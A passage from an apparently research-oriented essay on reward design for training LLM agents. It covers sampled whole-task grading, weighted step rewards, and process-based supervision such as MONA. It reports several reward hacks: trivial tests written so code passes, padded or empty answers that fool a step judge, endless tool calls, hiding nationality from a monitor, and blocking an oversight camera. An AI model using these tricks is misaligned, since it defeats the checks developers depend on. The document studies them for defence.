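| Pass | Succeeds | 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pass | Fails | 10% | 1 | −9 | 0 |
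| Fail | Fails | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the simpler rule of using $G$ for graded runs and $L$ for all others, a run in which the parts pass but the whole fails would still earn 0.9 on average, so the agent would gain nearly as much from gaming the local checks as before.

The correction adds noise. For any one run, $L$ and $G$ are fixed and only $A$ is random, with variance $q(1-q)$. Multiplying $A$ by $(G-L)/q$ multiplies its variance by the square of that number. Averaged over all runs, this gives

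$$\text{added variance} = \frac{1-q}{q}\;\mathbb{E}\big[(G-L)^2\big]$$

Both scores are 0 or 1 here, so the mean squared gap equals the rate of disagreement, 0.1. At $q = 0.1$, the added variance is $9 \times 0.1 = 0.9$. If the developer drops $L$ and scores only graded runs, the reward is $(A/q)\,G$, which is 10 for a graded success and 0 otherwise. The mean squared gap is then 0.6, and the added variance rises to 5.4. For comparison, the variance of $G$ is 0.24.

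Rare large penalties can also cause trouble in the training algorithm. Meng and colleagues, who used a correction of the same form, warn that at low selection rates a single correction can dominate a batch. Many versions of GRPO instead lose the size of the penalty, because they divide each advantage by the standard deviation of its group. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group pass their local checks and the grader fails one of them. That rollout's advantage is −2.65 whether its reward was −9 or 0. The division cancels the factor $1/q$, so the correction no longer makes up for the ungraded failures. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), which corrects rewards for a different kind of error, avoids this by putting the corrected value directly into the update.

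### When the local score is worth using

The comparison between 0.9 and 5.4 somewhat overstates the benefit of a local score, because a developer without one could replace $L$ with a constant, such as the average success rate of 0.6. The mean squared gap would be 0.24 and the added variance 2.16. In this example, a pass/fail local check adds less noise than the constant only if it disagrees with the whole-task grade in less than 24% of runs.

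Statisticians have studied the same trade-off as a way to reduce the cost of measurement. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) combines many cheap predictions with a small set of reliable labels, using the labels to estimate the predictions' error and adjust for it. But if the predictions are inaccurate, the result can be less precise than an estimate from the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by automatically choosing a weight $\lambda$ for the predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is right on average for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the predictions are biased.

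In the reward, this means replacing $L$ with $\lambda L$ in both places. With the numbers above, the best weight is about 0.86, and it reduces the added variance from 0.9 to 0.77. A poor local score would get a weight close to 0.

Prediction-powered inference also gives a better estimate of how often the whole task succeeds. With 10,000 runs and 1,000 grades, the corrected success rate has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. The developer would need about 2,100 grades to reach that precision without the local scores. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives formulas for these sample sizes and warns that researchers who treat predictions as reliable labels will plan samples that are too small.

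### What random inspection can save

Tax offices and food inspectors also check only some cases. A standard argument in the economics of inspection is that rare checks can deter as well as frequent ones if the penalty rises in proportion. The corrected reward raises the penalty automatically. At a grading rate of 10%, an agent that games its local checks gains 1 point in nine runs out of ten, on average, and loses 9 points in the other.

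The comparison with tax audits doesn't hold early in training. Taxpayers can respond to announced fines before anyone audits them, but a policy changes only in response to rewards it has received. If 10% of runs are graded, the first gamed run the grader catches is on average the tenth, and training reinforces the gaming until then.

How often to grade depends on what a grade costs. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that must pay to see each reward. They found that working out the long-term value of this information is intractable even in very simple problems, so they relied on rules of thumb. With a fixed grading rate, the calculation is easier. Say a run costs 1 unit and a grade costs 100, as it might if an expert has to read the result. For the same total budget, the noise in the average reward is proportional to the variance per run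 times the cost per run:

| Grading rate | Variance per run | Cost per run | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.14 | 2 | 20.3 |
| 10% | 1.14 | 11 | 12.5 |
| 30% | 0.47 | 31 | 14.7 |
| 100% | 0.24 | 101 | 24.2 |

Grading a tenth of the runs is only about twice as efficient as grading all of them. The best rate here is about 8%, and it falls as the square root of the cost of a grade rises. If a grade costs no more than a run, the developer should grade every run. Random grading therefore makes sense when the grader is an expert or a slow simulation, but not when it is a test suite that finishes in seconds.

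### Keeping the sample random

The average reward equals $G$ only if every run has the stated chance of being graded. Suppose failed trips tend to take longer, and the grader skips any that don't finish on time. If failed runs are then graded only 5% of the time but the developer still divides by 10%, a run that passes its local checks but fails as a whole earns $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ on average instead of 0.

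In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write mathematical proofs using a mixture of true and predicted grades. Lean, a program that checks proofs exactly, needed about 420 seconds per training step. The researchers stopped it after about 90 seconds, when a faster neural scorer had finished, and used the scorer's predictions for the proofs Lean hadn't checked yet. About 43% of proofs got a true verdict. These were the proofs whose checks finished early, not a random sample, and the researchers didn't correct for this.

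They tried this with three scorers:

| Source of rewards | Problems solved in one attempt | Wrong proofs the scorer accepted late in training |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 53.8% | – |
| Lean for all proofs | 62.4% | – |
| Lean and the best scorer | 62.2% | 28.9% |
| Lean and a weaker scorer | 57.6% | 74.1% |
| Lean and the weakest scorer | 48.4% | 99.6% |
| The best scorer without Lean | 59.0% | not reported |

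With a good scorer, the mixture worked almost as well as full checking and took 31% less time per training step. With the weakest scorer, the model ended up worse than before training, even though Lean still graded about a third of the proofs. The scorer's errors had become so common that the model had probably learned to exploit them. Most of these results come from a single training run, but the differences are large.

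Giving every third run a true grade therefore doesn't protect against a bad local score if the other two runs keep that score. Milikic and colleagues did not test random selection with the correction, which would have given a wrong proof zero reward on average, however bad the scorer was.

A developer can grade suspicious-looking runs more often than others, and the correction still works if each run's own selection probability replaces $q$. Meng and colleagues require that every run have some minimum chance of selection, that the developer record the probability actually used, and that nobody quietly drop a selected run. They also fixed their predictions before collecting the results that would correct them. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes a different approach, which selects the most valuable samples for true labels and uses the model's own pseudo-labels for the rest. That may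 make better use of a small budget, but the developer can't apply this correction without known selection probabilities.

### Graded runs that look different

Random selection doesn't help if the agent can tell which runs will be graded. Suppose the graded trips use a real booking site and the others use a simulator. An agent could learn to complete the task properly on the real site and exploit the local checks in the simulator. At a grading rate of 10%, it would earn full reward in every run while failing up to 90% of them, and none of the failures would be graded.

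The simplest precaution is to pick which runs to grade after they have finished, when the agent can no longer react. This only works if all the parts ran together in every run, because otherwise there is no finished result to grade. If the hotel agent normally trains alone on made-up requests and works with the other agents only when it is graded, the real requests may look different enough for it to tell that it is being graded. The grades also wouldn't describe the runs they are meant to correct, because those runs never produced a whole trip.

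Some related methods fix in advance which tasks get true labels. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which trains models to verify claims, splits the claims into labelled and unlabelled groups before training and keeps the split throughout. A model that sees the same claims many times could in principle learn which ones have labels. Making a new random draw for every run avoids this problem.

### Mistakes by the grader

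The correction makes the average reward equal to what the grader reports. If the grader never checks the time of the last bus, trips that end at the airport will earn full marks.

Grading mistakes also distort the search for failures. If the grader notices only half of the failures, the chance of finding none in the 500 graded runs rises from 0.7% to 8%. A grader who also wrongly fails 2% of good runs will raise about ten false alarms, more than the number of real failures.

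Even an exact checker can make mistakes because of time limits. Milikic and colleagues rechecked 870 proofs that had timed out after a minute, allowing ten minutes each. Lean finished checking 797 of them, and 58% of those were correct. When Meng and colleagues corrupted 20% of the grader's labels, the share of fully correct answers on one set of questions fell from 36.8% to 30.2%, about the same share as for a method that used the replays without the correction.

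If the grader's error rates are known, a developer can correct for them too. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards* replaces the observed reward with an estimate of the true one. For a grader that passes a fraction $a$ of bad runs and fails a fraction $b$ of good ones, such an estimate is

$$\hat{G} = \frac{\text{grade} - a}{1 - a - b}$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, a pass is worth 1.29 and a fail −0.14, so good runs average 1 and bad runs average 0. But the error rates can change as the agent trains. Milikic and colleagues' best scorer accepted 17.8% of wrong proofs early in training and 28.9% later. A developer would have to keep measuring the rates with a more reliable grader.

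### What a failed grade leaves open

A failed grade is one score for the whole trip, so it doesn't show which agent was at fault. If all the agents get the corrected reward, the reward for the agent that made a good dinner reservation also drops to −9. Over many runs, each agent's average reward equals the team reward, and finding the agent at fault still requires something like replaying the trip with one part changed.

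The correction also removes the main advantage of local rewards early in training. While almost every trip fails, the hotel agent's corrected reward for finding rooms within budget is close to 0 on average. The local score only reduces the grading needed to estimate the whole-task reward, which doesn't help with a task that no rollout completes.

### Evidence from training experiments

No published experiment seems to have trained separate parts on local rewards and corrected those rewards with randomly sampled whole-task grades. Zhang's survey of 84 selected works up to May 2026 sorts the rewards for teams of language models into eight families, none of which is a random whole-task grade, though the survey could have missed some works. For now, the support for this remedy comes from the calculations above and from experiments in related settings.

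Earlier papers have studied agents that learn when only some of their experience has a true reward. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016) studied agents that could observe their reward in a few settings but had to succeed in many others. *TraPO* (2025) reported that a language model trained with true answers for 10% of its data came close to one trained with all of them. For the rest of the data, it used the model's most frequent answer in place of the true one. In both papers, the true rewards belong to particular settings or questions rather than to randomly chosen runs.

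Meng and colleagues' experiment is the closest match because it uses the corrected reward itself. Their agent answers questions by searching for and reading short texts. A model predicts how much each decision contributed to the final result. For a random subset of decisions, the researchers replay the task to the end, once with the agent's choice and once with an alternative, and use the difference in results to correct the prediction.

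They first tested the correction in a small artificial environment where they could calculate every decision's true contribution. With equal selection probabilities, it reduced the typical error of the estimates from 0.116 to 0.065 and almost completely removed their bias. They then trained agents on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts. An answer counted only if it was correct and cited all the necessary evidence:

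| Credit for decisions | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| Predictions only | 34.5% |
| Replayed decisions only | 35.0% |
| Both, with equal selection probabilities | 35.9% |
| Both, with more replays where they matter most | 36.8% |

The results fall in the order the variance formula would suggest. Each figure is an average over eight training runs, but results varied by about a point or more between runs. The 1.3-point gain from plain random selection could therefore be luck, though the 2.3-point gain from the full method is less likely to be. When the researchers weakened their predictor, the agent did no better than when every prediction was set to zero, which amounts to having no predictor.

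These grades were for single decisions by one agent, and the predictor had learned from earlier replays. A fixed local check that an agent has learned to game could be wrong much more often, which would make the corrections noisier. The full method also lost its advantage at the largest compute budget that Meng and colleagues could compare on MuSiQue, where replaying decisions with equal probabilities worked better than choosing them by importance.

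## Combining step rewards with whole-task rewards

When almost every rollout fails, even a perfectly accurate whole-task grade gives an agent little to learn from. A judge can score single steps from the first rollout on, but an agent can learn to satisfy the judge without finishing the task. Developers therefore often use both kinds of reward, and how they combine them affects which behaviour earns the most reward.

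Suppose that in a gamed run, an agent planning the Lisbon trip compares flights, reads hotel reviews and checks the weather until it runs out of time. The judge approves every step, but the agent never books anything. In an honest run, the agent tries to complete the task, the judge approves 60% of its steps, and it succeeds with probability $p$.

Let $G$ be 1 if the whole task succeeds and 0 if it fails, $S$ the share of steps that the judge approves, and $w$ the weight on steps. $M$ is the score of the worst step, which is 1 if the judge approves every step and 0 otherwise. With $w = 0.5$, four common rules give these rewards:

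| Rule | Reward | Gamed run | Honest success | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $(1-w)G + wS$ | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Faded step reward | The same, with $w$ falling to 0 | 0.5, later 0 | 0.8, later 1 | 0.3, later 0 |
| Conditional step reward | $G\,(1-w+wS)$ | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Worst step | $(1-w)G + wM$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Unlike potential-based shaping, all four can change which policy is best, although the faded rule does so only until $w$ reaches 0.

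### How much weight the steps can have

Under the weighted sum, a gamed run earns $w$ and an honest run earns $(1-w)p + 0.6w$ on average. Honesty earns more if

$$(1-w)\,p + 0.6w > w, \quad \text{or} \quad w < \frac{p}{p+0.4}$$

$w$ can be as high as 0.71 if honest runs always succeed, but it has to stay below 1/3 if they succeed 20% of the time. A large weight is therefore most dangerous for agents that rarely succeed, which are also the agents that most need step rewards.

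The 0.4 in the formula is the share of honest steps that the judge rejects. If the judge rejected only 10% of them, the limit at $p = 0.2$ would rise from 1/3 to 2/3.

*Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha et al., 2026) used a weighted sum of rewards to train agents that write research reports. A judge's grade for the content counted for 70% of the reward, and citations, format and searching counted for 10% each. Three tool calls were enough for full marks on searching. An agent could therefore search three times, accurately cite one irrelevant source and score up to 0.3 without answering the question. A report that met half of the content requirements and got full marks for everything else would score 0.65, so the small weights limited the gain from this shortcut.

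### A judge that approves too much searching

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) compared fixed and faded step rewards in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on four kinds of film-trailer editing: selecting shots, ordering them, trimming them, and adding sound and transitions. The last, called Fine Cut, took by far the most turns. One language model judged the steps, and a different one helped score the finished edits.

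For turn $t$ of a rollout, the advantage was

$$A_t = A_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda A_{\text{step},t}$$

The first term is the usual GRPO advantage for the final score. The second compares the judge's score for this turn with its scores for the same turn in the other rollouts. The algorithm divides each term by its standard deviation, so $\lambda$ is not the same as $w$ in the calculation above. If all the rollouts in a group get the same final score, the first term is 0 and only the judge's scores affect the policy.

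In one version, $\lambda$ stayed at 0.5 for all 50 updates. In another, it fell from 0.5 to 0 between updates 20 and 30.

| Training | Overall score | Selecting shots | Fine Cut | Tool calls per run | Runs that hit a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.657 | 0.152 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.821 | 0.201 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Fixed step reward | 0.334 | 0.482 | 0.239 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
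| Faded step reward | 0.447 | 0.804 | 0.293 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the judge's scores kept rising while the final scores fell after update 30. The agent kept looking at footage and calling tools, and often ran out of turns or tokens before submitting anything. On shot selection, it did about as well as selecting every shot, which would score 0.478. Another look at the footage can be sensible by itself, so a judge may approve dozens of them in a run where the agent never submits anything.

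However, even the fixed step reward helped on Fine Cut. In the untrained model's runs on this task, the judge rated 17% of turns as good and 36% as bad. On the other three tasks, it rated 43% to 55% as good and 9% to 12% as bad. Outcome-only training gives every turn in a run the same credit, which may work worse when a run contains many good and many bad turns.

### Fading the step reward

Fading gave the best overall result in this experiment, mostly because of its score on Fine Cut. On the other three kinds of editing, it averaged 0.568, compared with 0.559 for outcomes alone. Zhao and colleagues evaluated each trained model four times but compared only one model per method, so retraining could change the ranking.

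The step reward also affected the agent's behavior after its weight reached 0. Twenty updates later, the agent still made almost twice as many tool calls as the one trained only on outcomes, and it hit a limit more often.

It is also difficult to time the fading of the step reward. The agent may already have learned to game the reward if it fades too late, while fading it too early may stall learning because almost every rollout still fails. Zhao and colleagues chose the interval for fading after seeing when the fixed-weight run went wrong.

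Fading starts with a large weight, when gaming would be most rewarding. The calculation for the weighted sum would suggest the opposite schedule, with a small weight that grows as $p$ rises. Fading can still work because an agent needs time to discover the gamed strategy, and the developer removes the reward before then.

The Kimi team faded two auxiliary rewards when it trained its orchestrator. *Kimi K2.5* gives the full reward as

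$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

Here $r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the result of the whole task. The first term rewards the orchestrator for launching sub-agents. Without it, the orchestrator tended to do everything itself, which the team calls *serial collapse*. But this reward encourages *spurious parallelism*, in which the orchestrator launches many sub-agents without usefully dividing the task. The team therefore added $r_{\text{finish}}$, which rewards completed subtasks.

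As with RAO's delegation bonus, trivial subtasks can still raise both auxiliary rewards, at least until $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ reach 0.

The team also limited the number of *critical steps*, which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent at each stage. If the orchestrator takes one step to launch three sub-agents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage has 31 critical steps. Splitting the longest job evenly between two sub-agents reduces this to 16. Adding five sub-agents with trivial jobs wouldn't change the count, so the limit encourages useful splits without penalizing useless ones.

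Accuracy and parallelism both increased during training. But *Kimi K2.5* doesn't compare this reward with one whose auxiliary weights stay fixed, and Zhang notes that the published description is not detailed enough to reproduce the training. The paper shows that a large developer uses fading, but gives little evidence about how much it helps.

### Rewarding steps only after a success

The conditional rule gives a gamed run no reward, whatever the value of $w$, but it also removes the early signal. When every rollout in a GRPO group fails, every reward is 0, just as with outcome rewards alone. The weighted sum would still distinguish between the failures by their step rewards.

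| Honest success rate $p$ | Highest safe $w$ in the weighted sum | Groups of eight honest runs with no reward under the conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.33 | 17% |
| 5% | 0.11 | 66% |
| 1% | 0.02 | 92% |

If step rewards count only when the whole task succeeds, an agent that succeeds 1% of the time learns almost nothing from them. Adding step rewards to the whole-task reward in a weighted sum is safe only if their weight is so small that they have little effect on training.

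Conditional rewards can also favour a worse strategy. Suppose one strategy succeeds 70% of the time with 60% of its steps approved, and another succeeds 60% of the time with all of its steps approved. With $w = 0.5$, the first gets an average reward of $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$ and the second gets 0.60. An agent can raise its reward further by padding a successful run with easy steps. Adding 30 approved steps to a run with 6 of 10 steps approved raises the approved share from 60% to 90%.

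### Dividing one reward among subtasks

Terzolo and colleagues' method, RLDS, is related to the conditional rule because it gives subtasks credit only out of the reward for the whole run. For each type of task, the researchers write a fixed list of subtasks with importance weights. Training then works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the same task six times, and the environment scores each run.
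2. The same model grades every run from 1 to 5 on each subtask and names the turn that decided how that subtask went.
3. For up to three of the worst failures, the model writes down what went wrong and tries again from the turn where it made the mistake. It grades these runs too.
4. A program divides each run's reward among the subtasks according to their grades.
5. It compares each share with the group's average for that subtask and multiplies the difference by the subtask's importance weight.
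6. The resulting credit goes mainly to turns near the one that decided the subtask.

The model also trains to imitate its successful retries. If a run has reward $R$ and subtask $k$ gets grade $g_k$, its share is

$$r_k = R \cdot \frac{g_k - 1}{\sum_j (g_j - 1)}$$

With a reward of 0.8 and two subtasks graded 5 and 2, the shares are 0.64 and 0.16. If the run earns 0, both shares are 0, whatever the grades. If every subtask is graded 1, the program divides the reward equally.

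Terzolo and colleagues argue that the model can't raise its reward by grading itself generously, because the shares always add up to $R$. This is true before step 5, but the importance weights then change the totals. In the game FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes, path planning has a weight of 0.35 and the other four subtasks have lower ones. A successful run with top grades on all five subtasks gets a weighted total of 0.20, while one with a 5 for path planning and a 1 for everything else gets 0.35. The grades therefore affect how strongly training reinforces a success, and they can favour a run that did worse on most subtasks.

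The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks, including ScienceWorld, a text simulation in which the agent carries out science experiments, and DeepResearch, the report-writing task described above.

| Task | Relative gain over plain GRPO | Change in time per training step |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 26.7% ± 4.8% | −11% |
| FrozenLake | 11.7% ± 3.8% | +139% |
| HotpotQA | 1.9% ± 5.1% | +126% |
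| DeepResearch | 0.7% ± 1.7% | +64% |

The gains were 11.5 points on ScienceWorld and 9.8 on FrozenLake, with no clear gain on HotpotQA or DeepResearch. Terzolo and colleagues attribute this to how much results varied across subtasks within a run. In ScienceWorld, a run was often above average on one subtask and below average on another, which a single score can't show. On HotpotQA and DeepResearch, the subtasks mostly went well or badly together, so dividing the reward added little.

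Plain GRPO had no retries and no imitation training, so these gains don't show what the division alone contributed. The error margins also cover only the choice of test tasks, not differences between training runs.

Early rewards were less of a problem in ScienceWorld because its simulator gives partial credit for unfinished experiments. But in a task about electrical conductivity, for example, an agent could game this credit by picking out the object and putting it in an answer box without testing it. The researchers cut the score to a quarter if an agent reached at least half marks on such a task without taking any experimental action. Otherwise, RLDS would have divided the undeserved points among the subtasks.

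### Taking the worst step

Another problem with adding up step scores is that many good steps can hide a bad one. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, used the lowest score in place of the sum. Suppose that in the Lisbon example, the judge notices that the hotel's front desk closes too early:

| Step | Judge's score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
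| Find a flight | 0.8 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| Compare fares | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Book the hotel | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Reserve dinner | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

With the sum, each step's credit is its own score plus all later scores. Even the bad booking gets positive credit because the dinner reservation follows it. With the worst-step rule, every step up to the booking gets −0.6 and the dinner reservation gets no credit. Padding the task with approved steps no longer increases the reward, because it can't raise the lowest score.

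In practice, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score $r_i$ by a weight that is much larger for low scores:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}} \cdot r_i$$

With their setting of $T = 0.1$, the hotel booking gets almost all of the weight.

They trained models on mathematics problems with a judge that scored each step of a solution. When they used the sum of the step rewards, training collapsed at training step 25, even when they added rewards for correct final answers. The judge gave high scores to planning and low scores to calculations with mistakes, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. By training step 80, the model's average score on five tests was about 30, down from 39.5 before training.

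Training with the worst-step rule stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The same model averaged 49.3 with step rewards alone, 48.3 with answer checks alone, and 53.3 with step rewards plus answer checks for a random tenth of the problems. Nearly all of the combination's lead came from one of the five tests, and on the other four, all three methods averaged 45 to 46. For two other models, the combination scored 2 to 4 points higher than either kind of reward alone.

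The worst-step rule does not stop an agent that can get every step approved. In the earlier calculation, an honest run with any rejected step earns only $(1-w)p$, and a gamed run still earns $w$. Honesty earns more only if

$$w < \frac{p}{1+p}$$

The limit is 0.5 when $p$ is 1 and about 0.17 when $p$ is 0.2, both lower than for the weighted sum.

### Judges that approve empty answers

Cheng and colleagues trained a model on the judge's scores alone, and after about 270 training steps it began to answer mathematics problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The judge scored each step without seeing what came after it, so it gave these replies high scores even though no solution followed. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems helped prevent this. Those problems were a fixed set, whereas whole-task grading uses a fresh sample of runs.

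A reward can also encourage an agent to change what counts as a step. In one version, the reward calculation penalised solutions with more steps, and the model learned to write everything as a single very long step, so the judge could no longer check the solution piece by piece.

Adding outcome rewards didn't prevent every collapse. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the step rewards, the model started producing long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker still marked correct. The judge missed the repetition too, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving such answers no reward hardly helped, because the model began repeating itself in ways the repetition detector missed.

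*CAPO* (2025) warns that any separate model used to assign credit can be gamed, although its own method uses a language model to mark the wrong steps. The method weights the whole answer and the individual steps separately, so a developer still has to choose how much to trust that model's marks.

Developers can test whether to trust the judge's scores by continuing several runs from steps it approved and several from steps it rejected. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, argues that the scores are only a proxy for a step's effect unless someone compares them with the results of such runs. A single test at the start of training could have missed the problem in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

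## Rewarding judged steps and keeping outcomes out

A developer can check a judge's scores against the results of finished runs. But if those results also count toward the reward, the agent is rewarded for anything that raises the final score, including tricks that nobody notices. Some researchers therefore want judges to score each step in advance, without seeing how the task turns out.

### Ought's case for judging the process

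Ought, the organisation behind the film-review experiment, argued for this approach in 2022. It described a spectrum of machine-learning systems. At one end, developers train the whole system on its final results. At the other, they break the task into pieces that people understand and supervise the reasoning in each piece.

Ought's example of a process is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The system searches for studies, checks whether each one is a randomised trial on similar people, discards the weak ones and combines the rest. People can trust the answer if every step is sound, even if nobody finds out whether the supplements helped. Engineers had similar reasons to expect the James Webb Space Telescope to work, since they built it from well-understood modules and followed a well-understood plan.

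Ought gave two reasons to prefer this kind of supervision. One is that many important tasks provide no results to learn from. Nobody can wait 30 years to see whether a vaccine forecast was right before adjusting the forecaster. If AI systems can learn only from results, they will improve fastest at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos.

The other reason is that systems can game measures of results, which only approximate what people want. Ought expected that sufficiently capable systems would eventually raise their scores in whatever way was easiest, for example by tampering with sensors. Systems have less incentive to do this if training never rewards them for those scores.

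Ought called this "safety by construction", but it works only if people can judge the pieces, which they often failed to do in the film-review experiment.

Ought also expected developers to be tempted away from this approach, because they can almost always improve a single metric by training all the parts together on it. After that, the parts may no longer have separate jobs that anyone understands. Ought hoped that a process-based system could itself reject such changes. One reader objected that the system's owners would have little reason to build this in, given the strong pressure on them to improve results.

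### Hacks that take several steps

Outcomes still influence training on judged steps if the algorithm passes later rewards back to earlier steps, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. A step can then earn credit for making a later reward easier to get.

Suppose the Lisbon agent first writes a checklist for a good trip, and a judge scores the checklist. The agent then plans the trip, and a program scores the plan by the share of checklist items it meets. A trivial checklist might list only a flight, a hotel and a dinner.

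| Checklist | Judge's score for the checklist | Program's score for the trip | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Trivial | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The judge prefers the thorough checklist, but ordinary training favours the trivial one because of the points it brings later.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this *multi-step reward hacking*. It defines the term as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and includes at least two steps that are each necessary for that reward but not sufficient alone. In *single-step reward hacking*, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear.

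The Google DeepMind researchers expect multi-step hacks to be harder to catch. An agent has more possible strategies over ten steps than over one, and it can use early steps to make later evaluations less reliable. It can also reach situations so unfamiliar that people can't tell which actions are good.

### What MONA optimises

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. "Myopic" means short-sighted. When ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent's action at step $i$, it aims to maximise the expected value of

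$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T$$

where $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. MONA instead aims to maximise

$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward from the task, which is often zero until the end. The *approval* $r^A_i$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In the checklist example, when MONA trains the first step, it compares only 0.8 with 0.5, so the agent learns to write the thorough checklist.

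The agent can therefore still learn to carry out long plans, but the overseer has to supply the foresight. Approval serves a similar purpose to the exit values in Dietterich's maze.

To train a language model this way, Farquhar and colleagues record complete rollouts, cut them into one-step episodes, add the approval, and then update the model as usual. The last step can still earn a reward for the final result. In the Lisbon example, the agent gets the program's score for planning the trip, but that score doesn't affect the reward for the checklist.

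The overseer can be a person, a language model or even a research team that spends weeks on one decision. The agent may explain its action first, although this gives it a chance to talk the overseer into a bad step. The overseer must not use the actual result of the action to judge it.

### What the theorem says about incentives

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what an agent has an incentive to control under each kind of training. They draw a diagram with arrows from the agent's action to everything it affects. The agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action through that thing to a reward that counts for the action.

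Under ordinary training, an action affects the current state and, through it, every later state in the task. All the rewards along the way count, so the agent has an incentive to control those later states and rewards. Under MONA, only the current step's reward and approval count, so the agent has an incentive to control those two and the current state, but nothing later. It gains nothing at this step from preparing a hack that would raise its reward ten steps later, even if it knows how.

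The proof relies on the diagram having no arrow from later events back to the approval. If the overseer waits to see what happens before approving, that arrow exists and the incentive to influence later events returns. Even when the theorem applies, the agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's opinion of the current step.

### Tests that are too easy

The researchers tested MONA in three environments they designed to make multi-step hacks possible. In each comparison, both agents received the same rewards, and the only difference was whether later rewards counted for earlier steps.

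In the coding environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to solve it. A language model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but it wasn't instructed to consider whether they covered the whole problem. The code's reward was the share of these tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers used their own, better tests only to measure the code's actual quality.

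Ten agents were trained with each method. After about 500 training steps, the agents given ordinary training wrote correct but trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, one agent repeated the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its code returned the list unchanged and passed all ten tests, while the MONA agent's code sorted the list.

Agents with ordinary training earned more of the reward used in training but did worse on the researchers' own tests. The weights encouraged this trade because the score for the tests counted only a tenth as much as the score for the code. Even worthless tests would have lost the agent only 0.1 points, while passing them could earn it up to 1 point. Under MONA, the weight doesn't affect which tests are best for the agent, because the code's reward isn't counted when comparing tests.

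The researchers had told the model it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions, to leave room for improvement. They suspect this changed what the agents tried during training, so the results may not carry over to a model that starts out trying to do well.

The reason MONA avoided trivial tests is also less obvious than it seems. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner of the MONA team discussed what would happen if the judge assessed only correctness. Trivial tests would then receive as much reward as thorough ones. MONA would give the agent no reason to write or avoid them, so whether it wrote them would depend on its initial habits.

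Lindner thought the judge in the experiment had probably favoured fuller tests without being told to, much as a person might find ten identical tests odd. The team didn't run a version that rewarded only correctness. MONA therefore seems to need an overseer who at least slightly prefers good steps, or an agent that doesn't start with bad habits.

### Loan decisions and a blocked camera

In the loan environment, the same model summarised a loan application and then decided whether to accept it, using only the summary. The model was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned it. But the researchers had built the data so that decisions based on nationality would score higher.

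The researchers trained five agents with each method. Nationality still influenced the decisions of agents with ordinary training, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The MONA agents' decisions didn't depend on nationality, and these agents scored about as well as an agent can without using it.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid world in which an agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in and earn 1 point for each. The agent loses 0.01 points per step, so the hack increases its total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps, and episodes last at most 50.

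Here the researchers could vary the *optimisation horizon*, the number of steps over which the agent maximises its reward. With a one-step horizon, which is MONA, the agent didn't learn the hack, but hacking became more likely as the horizon grew. A more complicated hack, which needed three boxes to block the camera, appeared only at longer horizons. A developer could therefore allow some planning ahead, but would have to guess how many steps the simplest hack takes.

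The researchers based approval on the values of a policy that already did the task correctly, sometimes with random noise added. With more noise, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons led to good performance without hacking. The experiment tests MONA's incentives but doesn't show whether people could supply such approval for a task they can't do themselves.

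Another experiment tested whether MONA merely keeps agents from discovering a hack. The researchers started training with a neural network that always blocked the camera. In all three runs, MONA trained it to stop blocking the camera and do the task properly.

### When approval depends on results

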